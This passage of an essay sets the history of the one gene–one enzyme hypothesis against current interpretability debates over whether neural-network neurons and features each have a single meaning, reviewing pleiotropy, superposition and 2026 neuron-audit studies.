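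Splicing was a more serious problem for the hypothesis. In 1977 the groups of Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts discovered that the useful parts of a gene can be separated by stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy before joining the rest, a process called splicing. A cell can often splice RNA from the same gene in more than one way, which is called alternative splicing. Suppose a gene has four useful segments, and the cell always keeps the first and last but can keep or drop either of the middle two. It can then make four different RNAs, and so up to four different polypeptides, from one gene. Which ones it makes may depend on the type of cell and its conditions.

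This also weakens the 1945 reply to pleiotropy. Tatum and Beadle could trace a gene's several effects to one starting point because they assumed that each gene had one primary product. If a gene has several primary products, some of its effects may have separate starting points inside the cell, even though they share a stretch of DNA.

Davis lists later complications, including genes inside other genes, overlapping genes, and RNA copies that span two genes. He concludes that biologists no longer have even a working definition of a gene. Biologists can't say whether each gene has exactly one product until they decide where one gene stops and the next begins.

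### Three verdicts

Most of Beadle's contemporaries thought he had gone too far. In 1945 he lectured on the hypothesis at about two dozen American colleges and universities and made few converts. At the 1951 Cold Spring Harbor symposium, a major meeting of geneticists, the prevailing opinion was that the idea was a vast oversimplification, and Beadle remembered being able to count the believers he knew on the fingers of one hand. He thought the difficulty largely disappeared once biologists understood the structure of DNA and how it directs the making of proteins, because they could then restate the idea as one functional stretch of DNA for one primary polypeptide chain. By that account, most biologists accepted the hypothesis only in its revised form, and there was never a long period in which they all believed the original before giving it up.

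Horowitz, in his memoir of Beadle, says that the hypothesis was "eventually proved to be correct". He was not a neutral judge, since he had named it and spent years defending it. In a more exact article the following year, he calls the evidence for a one-to-one relation between genes and enzymes undeniable, but concedes a good deal by adding in brackets that "enzymes" really meant proteins, and that "proteins" later became "polypeptides". Still, he was mainly comparing the hypothesis with the view of Wilson and others that genes act only as a whole, and Beadle was plainly right to reject that view. Individual genes do specify individual molecules, and a biologist can find out which gene specifies which molecule.

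Davis writes that by 1958, "indeed, even by 1948", one gene–one enzyme was "simply the name of a research program", so productive that no one seemed to care whether the motto was affirmed, modified or abandoned. His own experience partly supports this, since Beadle smiled at the news that *pyr-3* had two functions and encouraged him to publish it. But his dates are hard to accept, because Horowitz and Leupold went to considerable trouble to defend the hypothesis in 1951, and Beadle was still offering evidence for its stricter form in his Nobel lecture of 1958, a year after Ingram's paper. His evidence was that independent mutations which damaged the same enzyme kept turning up in one small segment of the genetic material. Beadle evidently still thought that the hypothesis was a claim about the world and that the evidence favoured it.

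Davis is more persuasive on why it helped to begin with a simple rule. His model of *pyr-3* involves two supplies of carbamyl phosphate and a gene for two enzymes. He thinks such complications would easily have derailed Beadle and Tatum if they had believed in 1941 that these were possible. They worked with the mutants that made sense, which gave biochemists the order of steps in pathways such as the one for arginine. Davis needed that knowledge to see what was strange about the other mutants.

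## Three readings of the precedent: a warning, an encouragement, or no evidence

An interpretability researcher could draw opposite lessons from the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis. It was false as Beadle first worded it, which is a reason to distrust similar rules, but adopting one could still be worthwhile because the hypothesis led to a great deal of good biology. Genes and neurons may also have too little in common for either lesson to apply. Few people have defended any of these positions in full, but several writers defend some of the premises.

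### The warning

1. Beadle, Tatum and their colleagues had what looked like good evidence for a one-to-one rule between genes and enzymes.
2. Most of that evidence came from the cases that were easiest to study, such as mutants that a single nutrient could rescue.
3. When biologists examined more genes and proteins, and examined them more closely, they found exceptions to both halves of the rule.
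4. Interpretability researchers also have what looks like good evidence that many units stand for one concept each, and most of it also comes from the cases that are easiest to study.
5. They should therefore expect to find exceptions to both halves of their own rule as they examine networks more widely.

Most geneticists of the 1940s did not believe Beadle, so the evidence looked good mainly to the small group who worked with the mould. This hardly weakens the argument, because convenient cases are most likely to mislead the people who work with them every day.

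The premise about neural networks has a defender in Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), a personal essay that doesn't appeal to genetics, Smith sees a "real danger" in finding examples that fit a model and then assuming that they are typical. The essay separates three claims that researchers tend to accept together with superposition:

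- **Weak linear representation:** a network represents some or many of its features as directions.
- **Strong linear representation:** it represents all of them, or the vast majority, as directions.
- **Monosemanticity:** each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

The strong feature hypothesis combines strong linear representation with monosemanticity. If both are true, a long enough list of features is a complete description of the network. Smith thinks considerable evidence supports the weak claim about directions, but that this evidence gives little support to the strong one. A researcher who finds a thousand directions with clear meanings has shown that at least a thousand exist, but not how much of the network's computation they account for.

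Someone can also accept superposition and even strong linear representation while rejecting monosemanticity. Smith's example is a loop counter, a variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. Suppose a network represents such a variable with its own direction. A researcher who collects the texts that activate this direction most strongly may find nothing in common among them, because the count isn't a property of the text. By this usual test, the direction would probably seem polysemantic, even though it has a single function that nobody can understand without understanding the procedure that uses it.

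The opposite mistake is also possible. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, while an SAE with enough latents might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as red circles or blue squares. Each of the nine would have a clear meaning, but none would be a unit that the network uses. With four attributes of ten values each, the gap would be much larger, because the network would need 40 directions to represent 10,000 combinations.

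Smith also doubts that a network needs a direction for all its knowledge, and uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program might explicitly represent the board without explicitly representing the rule that knights move in an L shape, because a collection of smaller mechanisms could produce legal knight moves.

Smith still works with SAEs as part of his job. He is unsure how many people would defend the strong feature hypothesis if asked, but he objects that some research plans depend on it being true, above all the plan to make a network safe by listing all its features and checking each one. A list with a few gaps is still useful to a scientist, but much less useful to someone who wants a guarantee that nothing dangerous is missing.

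The warning's most doubtful claim is that the two fields are at the same stage. Evidence against the one-to-one assumption for neurons appeared early. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of neurons with several meanings from 2015 and 2016, and says that attention heads (the components that move information between words in a language model) have the same problem. If any part of interpretability resembles genetics in 1945, it is the newer hope that features, unlike neurons, will each have one function. The precedent is discouraging here as well, because "one gene–one polypeptide" also turned out to have exceptions. But almost every rule in biology has exceptions, so a useful warning has to give some idea of how common they are and whether they matter.

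### The encouragement

1. The one gene–one enzyme hypothesis led Beadle and Tatum to a method that they would otherwise have had little reason to try.
2. The results remained valuable after biologists revised the rule, and much of the rule survived in a refined form.
3. Biologists who thought that all the hereditary material contributes to everything made less progress in finding out what genes do.
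4. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between looking for separable units and treating a network as an indivisible whole.
5. They should therefore assume that there are separable units, and revise the assumption where it fails.

The first premise rests on Beadle's insistence that the hypothesis came before the mould experiments. He explained that the plan to start from known reactions followed logically from the belief that genes generally control reactions through enzymes. A geneticist without that belief would have had little reason to grow a thousand cultures hoping that one had lost the ability to make a single vitamin.

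The method soon helped with other questions. In 1944, according to Horowitz, biologists produced similar mutants in bacteria. Bacterial genetics had made little progress because experimenters lacked traits they could follow from one generation to the next, and the new mutants provided them. Tatum's student Joshua Lederberg was then able to show that bacteria recombine their genes.

Horowitz used the hypothesis to help explain how multi-step pathways evolved. Suppose a cell makes a useful substance D in three steps, from A to B to C to D, and has no use for B or C. Natural selection would not favour the first enzyme until the other two existed, and all three are very unlikely to appear at once. As Beadle explains the proposal, early organisms took D from their surroundings. A mutant that could make D from C, which was also in the surroundings, no longer depended on finding D. A later mutant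 could make C from B, and so on. The pathway therefore evolved backwards, and each new enzyme gave an advantage. This explanation requires that a single mutation can supply a new enzyme, which is much easier to believe if an enzyme depends on only one gene.

The opponents in this story are the holists, above all E. B. Wilson, who held that all the hereditary material played a part in every character. He described the egg as a "reaction-system" and thought that calling chromosomes or their parts "determiners" of particular characters was becoming obsolete. Horowitz replies that the holistic view is correct in "an obvious and not very interesting sense" but altogether wrong in a more important one.

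The fly experiments illustrate both senses. A great many genes contribute to the brown pigment in a fly's eyes, because the fly must survive and develop eyes to have any. But this doesn't explain why a cinnabar larva can restore the colour of a vermilion eye while a vermilion larva can't do the same for a cinnabar eye. Beadle and Ephrussi had to assign each gene its own step in making the pigment to explain that difference.

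It is less clear that holism was what held earlier biologists back. Horowitz also blames their organisms, which were often unsuitable for combining genetics with biochemistry. He acknowledges that Sewall Wright, J. B. S. Haldane and others had already worked out that genes must act through enzymes, but had not persuaded their colleagues that the link was direct and important. The idea evidently achieved little until someone found a suitable mould, so the later progress can't be credited to the hypothesis alone.

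The case for assuming that neural networks have separable units starts from the idea that explaining a complicated object involves breaking it into parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for reverse engineering a network: break it into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. If a test fails, the researcher can change either the proposed roles or the division into parts. Even a wrong division can therefore be a useful start, because without any division the researcher has nothing to test.

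Chris Olah, whose *Zoom In* had argued for studying networks neuron by neuron, defends this attitude in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He says there is "a virtue in taking hypotheses seriously", even those that may be wrong, and pushing them as far as they will go. He compares this to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the routine work scientists do within a framework they have agreed not to question for now. Olah thinks it helps for some people to be almost irrationally dedicated to a hypothesis, since most hypotheses fail and morale is hard to maintain. But he wants them to be able to step back and judge how confident they should be.

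Similar units keep turning up in different networks, which gives Olah another reason to expect natural units. Image-recognition networks repeatedly develop curve detectors, and neuroscientists have found curve detectors in monkeys. He suggests that training may be finding the natural ways to divide up a problem, though he calls this wild speculation.

In the interview, Olah defends the linear representation hypothesis, which he says fits everything he has seen. His argument is a good reason to look for meaningful directions, but a weaker reason to expect each direction to have one meaning, because the loop counter would also satisfy the hypothesis.

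He also cites the old theory in physics that heat is a substance, caloric, which flows from hot objects to cold ones. The theory was wrong, but Olah says that people who believed it still managed to develop engines. The philosopher John Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, uses the same theory as an example of reasoning that went astray. He points out that if heat is a fluid, the total amount of it should stay the same, and by the middle of the nineteenth century James Joule and others had shown that it doesn't. So caloric was good enough for some purposes and not for others. By the same logic, a one-to-one rule that is often wrong can be very useful to a researcher who wants to find one harmful mechanism in a network, but not to one who wants to certify that no such mechanism exists.

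### No evidence either way

1. A past case supports a prediction about a new one only if some fact that applies to the new case makes the predicted feature likely there too.
2. The gene rule failed for reasons that belong to cells: polypeptides from different genes join up, one polypeptide can contain two enzymes, and cells splice RNA in more than one way.
3. Neural networks contain no polypeptides or RNA, and they differ from genomes in origin, physical basis and accessibility.
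4. The failure of the gene rule therefore doesn't make it any more likely that a similar rule fails for networks.

The first premise comes from philosophers' work on what makes an argument from analogy good. In the simplest such argument, two things are alike in some respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of why this isn't enough. Being the same colour, as a relation between swans, has the same logical structure as being the same length, as a relation between lines. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions, and holds between A and C if it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that lines of the same length do.

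An argument from analogy also needs a connection between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse required this connection to be causal, and required that the two cases not differ in anything essential to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

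Norton thinks that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and that each analogy needs its own supporting fact. Galileo saw dark shapes on the moon that changed like the shadows of mountains on Earth, and concluded that the moon has mountains. The inference works because light travels in straight lines and tall objects block it, on the moon as on Earth. The moon also has depressions that resemble seas, but they contain no water. Both comparisons look reasonable, and we can tell which to trust only from facts about the moon.

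One fact that could play this role for genes and networks is the way they come into being. Olah says that researchers grow networks more than they make them, and he likens the result to an organism. Evolution and training both keep changes that improve the performance of the whole, and neither directly favors parts with only one function. If a second function for a part helps, either process may add it. This would explain why units with several functions might appear in both organisms and networks, but the connection is rather loose, and the differences between the two also need checking.

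| | Genes | Units of a network | What the difference could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mutation and natural selection, usually a few changes at a time | Training, which adjusts many weights together to reduce one loss | Whether units come to share work |
| Physical basis | Molecules, whose chemistry limits what their products can do | Numbers in a calculation | How easily a unit can take on an unrelated job |
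| Accessibility | Biologists work out much of what happens from indirect experiments | Researchers can read and change every number | How soon anyone notices that a rule is false |

These differences don't all support the conclusion that the precedent is irrelevant. Chemistry doesn't restrict a neuron, so it might acquire unrelated functions more easily than an enzyme does. Accessibility is an advantage for interpretability, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that biology offers nothing like it. But being able to inspect a unit doesn't change how many functions it has.

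### A one-to-one rule that held

The genetic code suggests that the failure of one biological rule isn't enough to cast doubt on others. A cell reads its RNA instructions in groups of three letters, called codons. In the standard code, 61 of the 64 codons each specify the next amino acid in a protein chain, and the other three tell the cell to stop. Those 61 codons cover only 20 amino acids, most of which have several codons. GAA and GAG, for example, both mean glutamic acid. The code is therefore not one-to-one, but a codon almost always has only one meaning.

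Each codon reliably stands for one amino acid because cells have machinery that matches the two. According to *The Origin of Prebiotic Information System in the Peptide/RNA World*, amino acids can't recognise codons themselves. Transfer RNA does this for them, by pairing with the codon at one end and carrying an amino acid at the other. Each of the 20 amino acids has its own enzyme that attaches it to the right transfer RNA. *Analysis of Genetic Code Ambiguity Arising from Nematode-Specific Misacylated tRNAs* puts the error rate at about one wrong amino acid per 10,000 codons. At that rate, a cell would make about 96 per cent of its copies of a 400-amino-acid protein without a mistake. Selection also acts strongly against changes to the code, because changing what one codon means would alter every protein that uses it.

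Even this rule has exceptions. *Non-Standard Genetic Codes Define New Concepts for Protein Engineering* counts 34 known variations on the code, but a codon whose meaning differs between species can still have a single meaning in each. A codon with two meanings in the same organism is a more serious exception. *On the Diversification of the Translation Apparatus across Eukaryotes* reports that the yeast *Candida* reads CUG as both serine and leucine. A methane-producing microbe reads UAG sometimes as "stop" and sometimes as the unusual amino acid pyrrolysine, depending partly on how much pyrrolysine is available. The codon occurs in 200 to 300 of the microbe's genes, according to Technology Networks' *This Microbe Breaks a Fundamental Rule of the Genetic Code*.

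Genes and the genetic code both evolved, so a shared origin alone can't settle whether a one-to-one rule will hold. A more informative question is whether anything keeps the functions separate. In the genetic code, 20 enzymes keep the meanings of codons separate. Ordinary training has no step that checks whether a neuron has kept to one meaning, so the success of the genetic code gives little reason to expect neurons to be monosemantic. This conclusion depends on how networks work, and the precedent only helped suggest what to look for.

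The codon example also shows how easy it is to choose a convenient precedent, since a pessimist can cite Beadle's hypothesis and an optimist the genetic code. Someone who wants a precedent closer to artificial networks can cite the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which takes the single nerve cell to be the unit of both structure and function. Sharkey and colleagues note that early interpretability work followed this doctrine, and that biological neurons also turned out to respond to several kinds of feature.

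Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, makes this worry a general objection. A historical case chosen because it fits a philosopher's claim is poor evidence for that claim. If the philosopher starts with the case instead, generalising from one example, or even two or three, is unreasonable. Pitt concludes that case studies are at best aids to thinking. Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, is more hopeful, partly because case studies can show how scientists have corrected the systematic biases of their own disciplines.

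Pitt's objection is convincing against anyone who uses the gene story to estimate a probability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogical arguments that make a conclusion probable from those that only show it deserves investigation. Darwin compared natural selection to animal breeding partly to show that his hypothesis was worth testing. The history of genetics could likewise show that it is worth checking whether a one-to-one rule is failing unnoticed.

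### Where the readings part

Which reading is right depends on four questions about networks and the people who study them.

1. **Do the units really have several functions?** The gene behind phenylketonuria has many effects but one function, while *pyr-3* has two functions of its own. The warning needs neurons or features that resemble *pyr-3*. If most polysemantic units turn out to have one role with several consequences, the encouragement gains.
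2. **Does a better unit exist?** Supporters of the encouragement expect researchers to replace neurons with something that fits the rule better, as biologists replaced enzymes with polypeptides. But a network may have no single correct set of parts. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* raises this possibility when it objects that there might not be one clean algorithm underneath.
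3. **Are functions spread over many units?** Every unit could have only one job and the one-to-one assumption would still be false if most jobs took many units. Haemoglobin needs two genes, which biologists could easily accommodate. A concept that needed thousands of neurons or features would be harder to deal with, and a tacit rule like the one for the knight might not appear in a list of features at all.
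4. **Could the methods have detected failure?** If researchers collect only the cases they can interpret, their rule will look better supported than it is, whether they study mould or language models. The two histories could share this cause even if genes and neurons have nothing else in common.

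## Is a neuron with several meanings like a gene with several effects?

Sickle-cell disease damages the blood, spleen, kidneys and lungs, and can cause strokes, all because of one wrong amino acid in haemoglobin. Once the altered protein has released its oxygen, its molecules stick together in long fibres, which stiffen red blood cells and bend them out of shape. These cells break down early, which causes anaemia, and they clog small blood vessels, which deprives the tissue beyond the blockage of oxygen. As with phenylketonuria, the gene's many effects follow from one molecular fault.

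Ducks have a gene with several effects for a different reason, which is that its protein does two unrelated jobs. The gene specifies lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that converts pyruvate to lactate and back in the heart and other tissues. In the late 1980s biochemists discovered that the lens of a duck's eye also contains large amounts of this protein, which helps to bend light. A lens protein has to stay dissolved and transparent at very high concentrations for years, and this doesn't depend on the reaction between pyruvate and lactate. Many other birds use argininosuccinate lyase, the enzyme that completes the synthesis of arginine, or a close relative of it, in their lenses in the same way.

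Biologists call a protein with unrelated functions a moonlighting protein. Constance Jeffery, who popularised the term in 1999, excluded proteins that arose from gene fusion, so the product of *pyr-3*, which has two enzymes in one chain, would probably not qualify. The distinction hardly matters for Beadle's hypothesis, because a gene for either kind of protein has more than one direct function. In the sickle-cell pattern, by contrast, every effect follows from one direct function, which can be called knock-on pleiotropy.

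Knock-on pleiotropy leaves the general form of Beadle's rule intact, as he and Tatum argued in 1945, because the rule concerned what a gene does directly, but moonlighting contradicts it. If polysemantic neurons follow the sickle-cell pattern, a researcher can hope to find one function behind each neuron's various meanings, but if they are like the duck's enzyme, no such function exists.

### How common is pleiotropy?

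The number of genes that biologists count as pleiotropic depends heavily on how many traits they examine. Suppose that deleting a gene has a 2 per cent chance of changing any given trait, independently of the others. A biologist who checks 10 traits has a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least two of them change. For the same gene, one who checks 500 traits has a chance of more than 99.9 per cent.

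Studies of human genetics have found more pleiotropy as the data have grown. In *Abundant Pleiotropy in Human Complex Diseases and Traits* (2011), Sivakumaran and colleagues reviewed published links between genetic variants and human traits, and classed 16.9 per cent of the genes as pleiotropic. In *A global overview of pleiotropy and genetic architecture in complex traits* (2019), Watanabe and colleagues used good data on 558 traits, and found that 90 per cent of the genome regions linked to a trait overlapped with regions linked to others. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one region can contain several genes, each affecting a different trait. Such studies also count some nearly identical traits separately, such as weight and waist size.

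In *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity* (2010), Wang, Liao and Zhang found that most genes in yeast, nematode worms and mice affect only a tiny fraction of the traits that biologists have measured. A gene can therefore affect several traits while leaving nearly all the others unchanged, which is very different from E. B. Wilson's holism.

None of these counts separates knock-on effects from moonlighting. To separate the two in yeast, *Toward a Molecular Understanding of Pleiotropy* (He and Zhang, 2006) compared genes whose loss disturbs many traits with genes whose loss disturbs few. The highly pleiotropic genes took part in more biological processes, and their proteins turned up in more parts of the cell and interacted with more other proteins. But they had no more molecular functions than the other genes. The paper concluded that pleiotropy generally comes from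 one molecular function involved in several processes.

Their method could only count functions that biologists had already recorded, and a protein's second function is easy to miss. Someone studying the chemistry of a duck's heart, for example, would be unlikely to look for the same protein in its eye. Databases list several hundred of these "moonlighting" proteins, many of them discovered by accident, so the true number is probably higher. Still, the best available evidence suggests that most pleiotropy is the kind Tatum and Beadle described, in which one function has several knock-on effects.

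### Triggers, actions and consequences

Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic when it has several effects, but interpretability researchers usually call a neuron polysemantic when several kinds of input activate it, whatever effects the neuron then has on the rest of the network.

| | Gene | Neuron in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Signals that make a cell produce the protein | Inputs that activate the neuron |
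| Direct action | What the protein does, such as one reaction | What the neuron adds to the model's calculation |
| Consequences | Effects on the organism's traits | Effects on later layers and on the next word |

Most neurons that researchers study in language models are in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which alternate with the attention heads. For each word or part of a word, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer uses and adds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what a neuron adds to the residual stream as its activation times one fixed vector. The activation changes from word to word, but the vector stays the same after training.

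Beadle's rule was about direct actions. A gene that is active in every tissue has many triggers, but that does not mean it has many functions. Similarly, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars breaks a comparable rule for neurons only if it does something different for each, or if what looks like one action is really two.

Superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons for lack of space, predicts that a neuron with two meanings has two separate functions. When a neuron that responds to both cars and cats fires for a car, it also contributes something catlike, and other neurons have to correct for that. Neither meaning is a consequence of the other, so the neuron resembles the duck's enzyme more than haemoglobin. Conflict between the two functions is also limited in similar ways. The duck mostly needs the protein as an enzyme in some cells and as a lens protein in others, while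 superposition works only if the features that share neurons seldom occur together. However, ducks reused the protein because it happened to suit the lens, not because they had run out of genes.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

By 2023 most interpretability researchers thought that neurons had at least as many functions as the duck's enzyme. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". In their small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its loosest measure.

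*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites three examples of neurons with several meanings from work by Dreyer and colleagues on the image-recognition network ResNet50. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with marks around it, so even some of these meanings may be related, though the birds are harder to connect to the other two.

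Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, called polysemanticity nearly ubiquitous and pointed out that sharing neurons can protect a network from noise as well as save space. Some training methods switch off a random fraction D of the neurons in each layer. Without redundancy, a network loses that fraction of its remaining information at every layer, so after N layers it keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity. With enough redundancy to correct errors, it can keep 1 − D. For D = 0.2 and ten layers, that is 11 per cent against 80 per cent. A network trained in this way can therefore benefit from spreading each concept over several neurons, which mixes concepts within each neuron, even if it has plenty of room.

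Almost all of this evidence came from small or old networks and from looking at triggers.

### Cammarata's change of mind

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the case against neurons that he had helped make. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the classic evidence, though he calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

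The best-known example of superposition in a real network was the car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal seems to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recover the car from the mixture. Cammarata now says nothing reads that combination. He never saw a second example, and as far as he knows, nobody has published one. This removes much of the suggestive evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of the toy models.

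Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. He concludes that the late layers were hard to interpret because of ordinary problems with the architecture, and that weak interpretability tools made them look worse.

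Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition more directly. If neurons take on unrelated meanings because a network is short of space, neurons in the smallest networks should mix unrelated meanings the most, but they didn't. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

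The toy networks in Elhage and colleagues' main experiments couldn't have found this solution. The features were independent of one another, so they didn't form sensible broader categories, and the training penalised a network for every feature it failed to recover. When Elhage and colleagues made features correlated instead, some networks did merge the correlated ones into a single shared direction. Real images contain many categories like "car". The retraining is therefore good evidence that a shortage of neurons needn't produce arbitrary mixtures. But it covers only one family of image classifiers, and what counts as "easily interpretable" is partly a matter of opinion.

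ResNet50 is an awkward case for Cammarata because it has residual connections, perhaps the best-known architectural aid to training deep networks, yet one of its neurons responds to both lipstick and wild boars. One possible answer is that these "neurons" are a different kind of unit. Residual connections let each block add to a running total, and the neurons in ResNet50's penultimate layer are entries in that total, not the internal neurons of a block. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, which has to carry everything that later layers might need, but not in its MLP neurons. She thinks that having superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a method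 that splits a network's weights into working components, which found fewer live components in the MLPs than there were neurons. If that is right, the MLPs have enough room for these components without superposition.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and they don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

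A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value. It passes the gate through a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to almost zero, then multiplies the result by the up value. When the gate is large and positive, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the up value. The neuron adds its vector w to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, and these can be two different jobs.

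Counting poles separately is reasonable, but it makes the 90 per cent a share of poles, not of neurons. If the two poles of each neuron were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles, and even those neurons could have one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative. This problem doesn't arise for neurons that only fire strongly in one direction, and there may be many of these. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, each with two poles, so 2 to 4 per cent of its poles is between 65,000 and 130,000.

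Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact number, because it changes with the layer, with what counts as one thing, and above all with how weak an activation the researcher counts. For example, the model has a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to technology of the time, such as steam engines. At first it appeared to have some unrelated functions too, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97 per cent of the neurons in the more closely examined samples were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were fairly small.

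He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that branch off from earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This is far from the packing together of unrelated concepts that superposition predicts, but it also differs somewhat from knock-on pleiotropy. The brain damage and unusual pigmentation of phenylketonuria have a common cause that is still present in the patient, whereas "Iy" and "do it yourself" share only a history. Someone who compared the two without knowing the steps between them could reasonably call them unrelated. The duck's enzyme has a similar history, since it was already a stable, soluble protein before it became part of a lens. Cammarata argues that such a history makes a neuron's further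 meanings intelligible. That helps researchers, but it doesn't show that the neuron has only one function.

### Tracing what drives a neuron and what uses it

In November, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. For each neuron, the team traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Because the modes depend on how a neuron works in the network, two inputs that look unrelated can belong to the same mode.

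Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, and their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They also tested how well short descriptions of the neurons matched their activity. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage.

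All of this applies mainly to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues give a reason to focus on them. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron's weak responses could therefore have many meanings without much affecting the model's predictions on average. But a weak response that matters once in a million words would barely change the average loss, so this result doesn't rule out such cases.

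inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, asking what share of its neurons each must keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also looked less sparse once inneratom-ai counted the expert that is always switched on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. By the original rule it then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8.

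These results contradict the title of Cammarata's essay more than its 90 per cent figure. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a word even if each neuron had only one meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

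inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the words that the router sends to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same words into groups, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. Similarly, a duck's lactate dehydrogenase would look like a protein with one job to someone who studied it only in the lens. It is unknown whether this applies to the model that Goodfire studied, and inneratom-ai notes that that model's router depends much less on which word it is handling.

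The number of meanings found for a neuron also depends on which texts are tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used, and wants to see the same tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, strings known to make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Geneticists have the same problem with pleiotropy, because a gene that seems to affect one trait may affect others under untested conditions. Any count of a neuron's meanings is therefore a minimum, since other texts may reveal more, and people worried about safety care most about the unusual texts.

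### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and both times it makes the word "John" more likely. Anyone who looked only at the triggers, computer security and the New Testament, would call the neuron polysemantic. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

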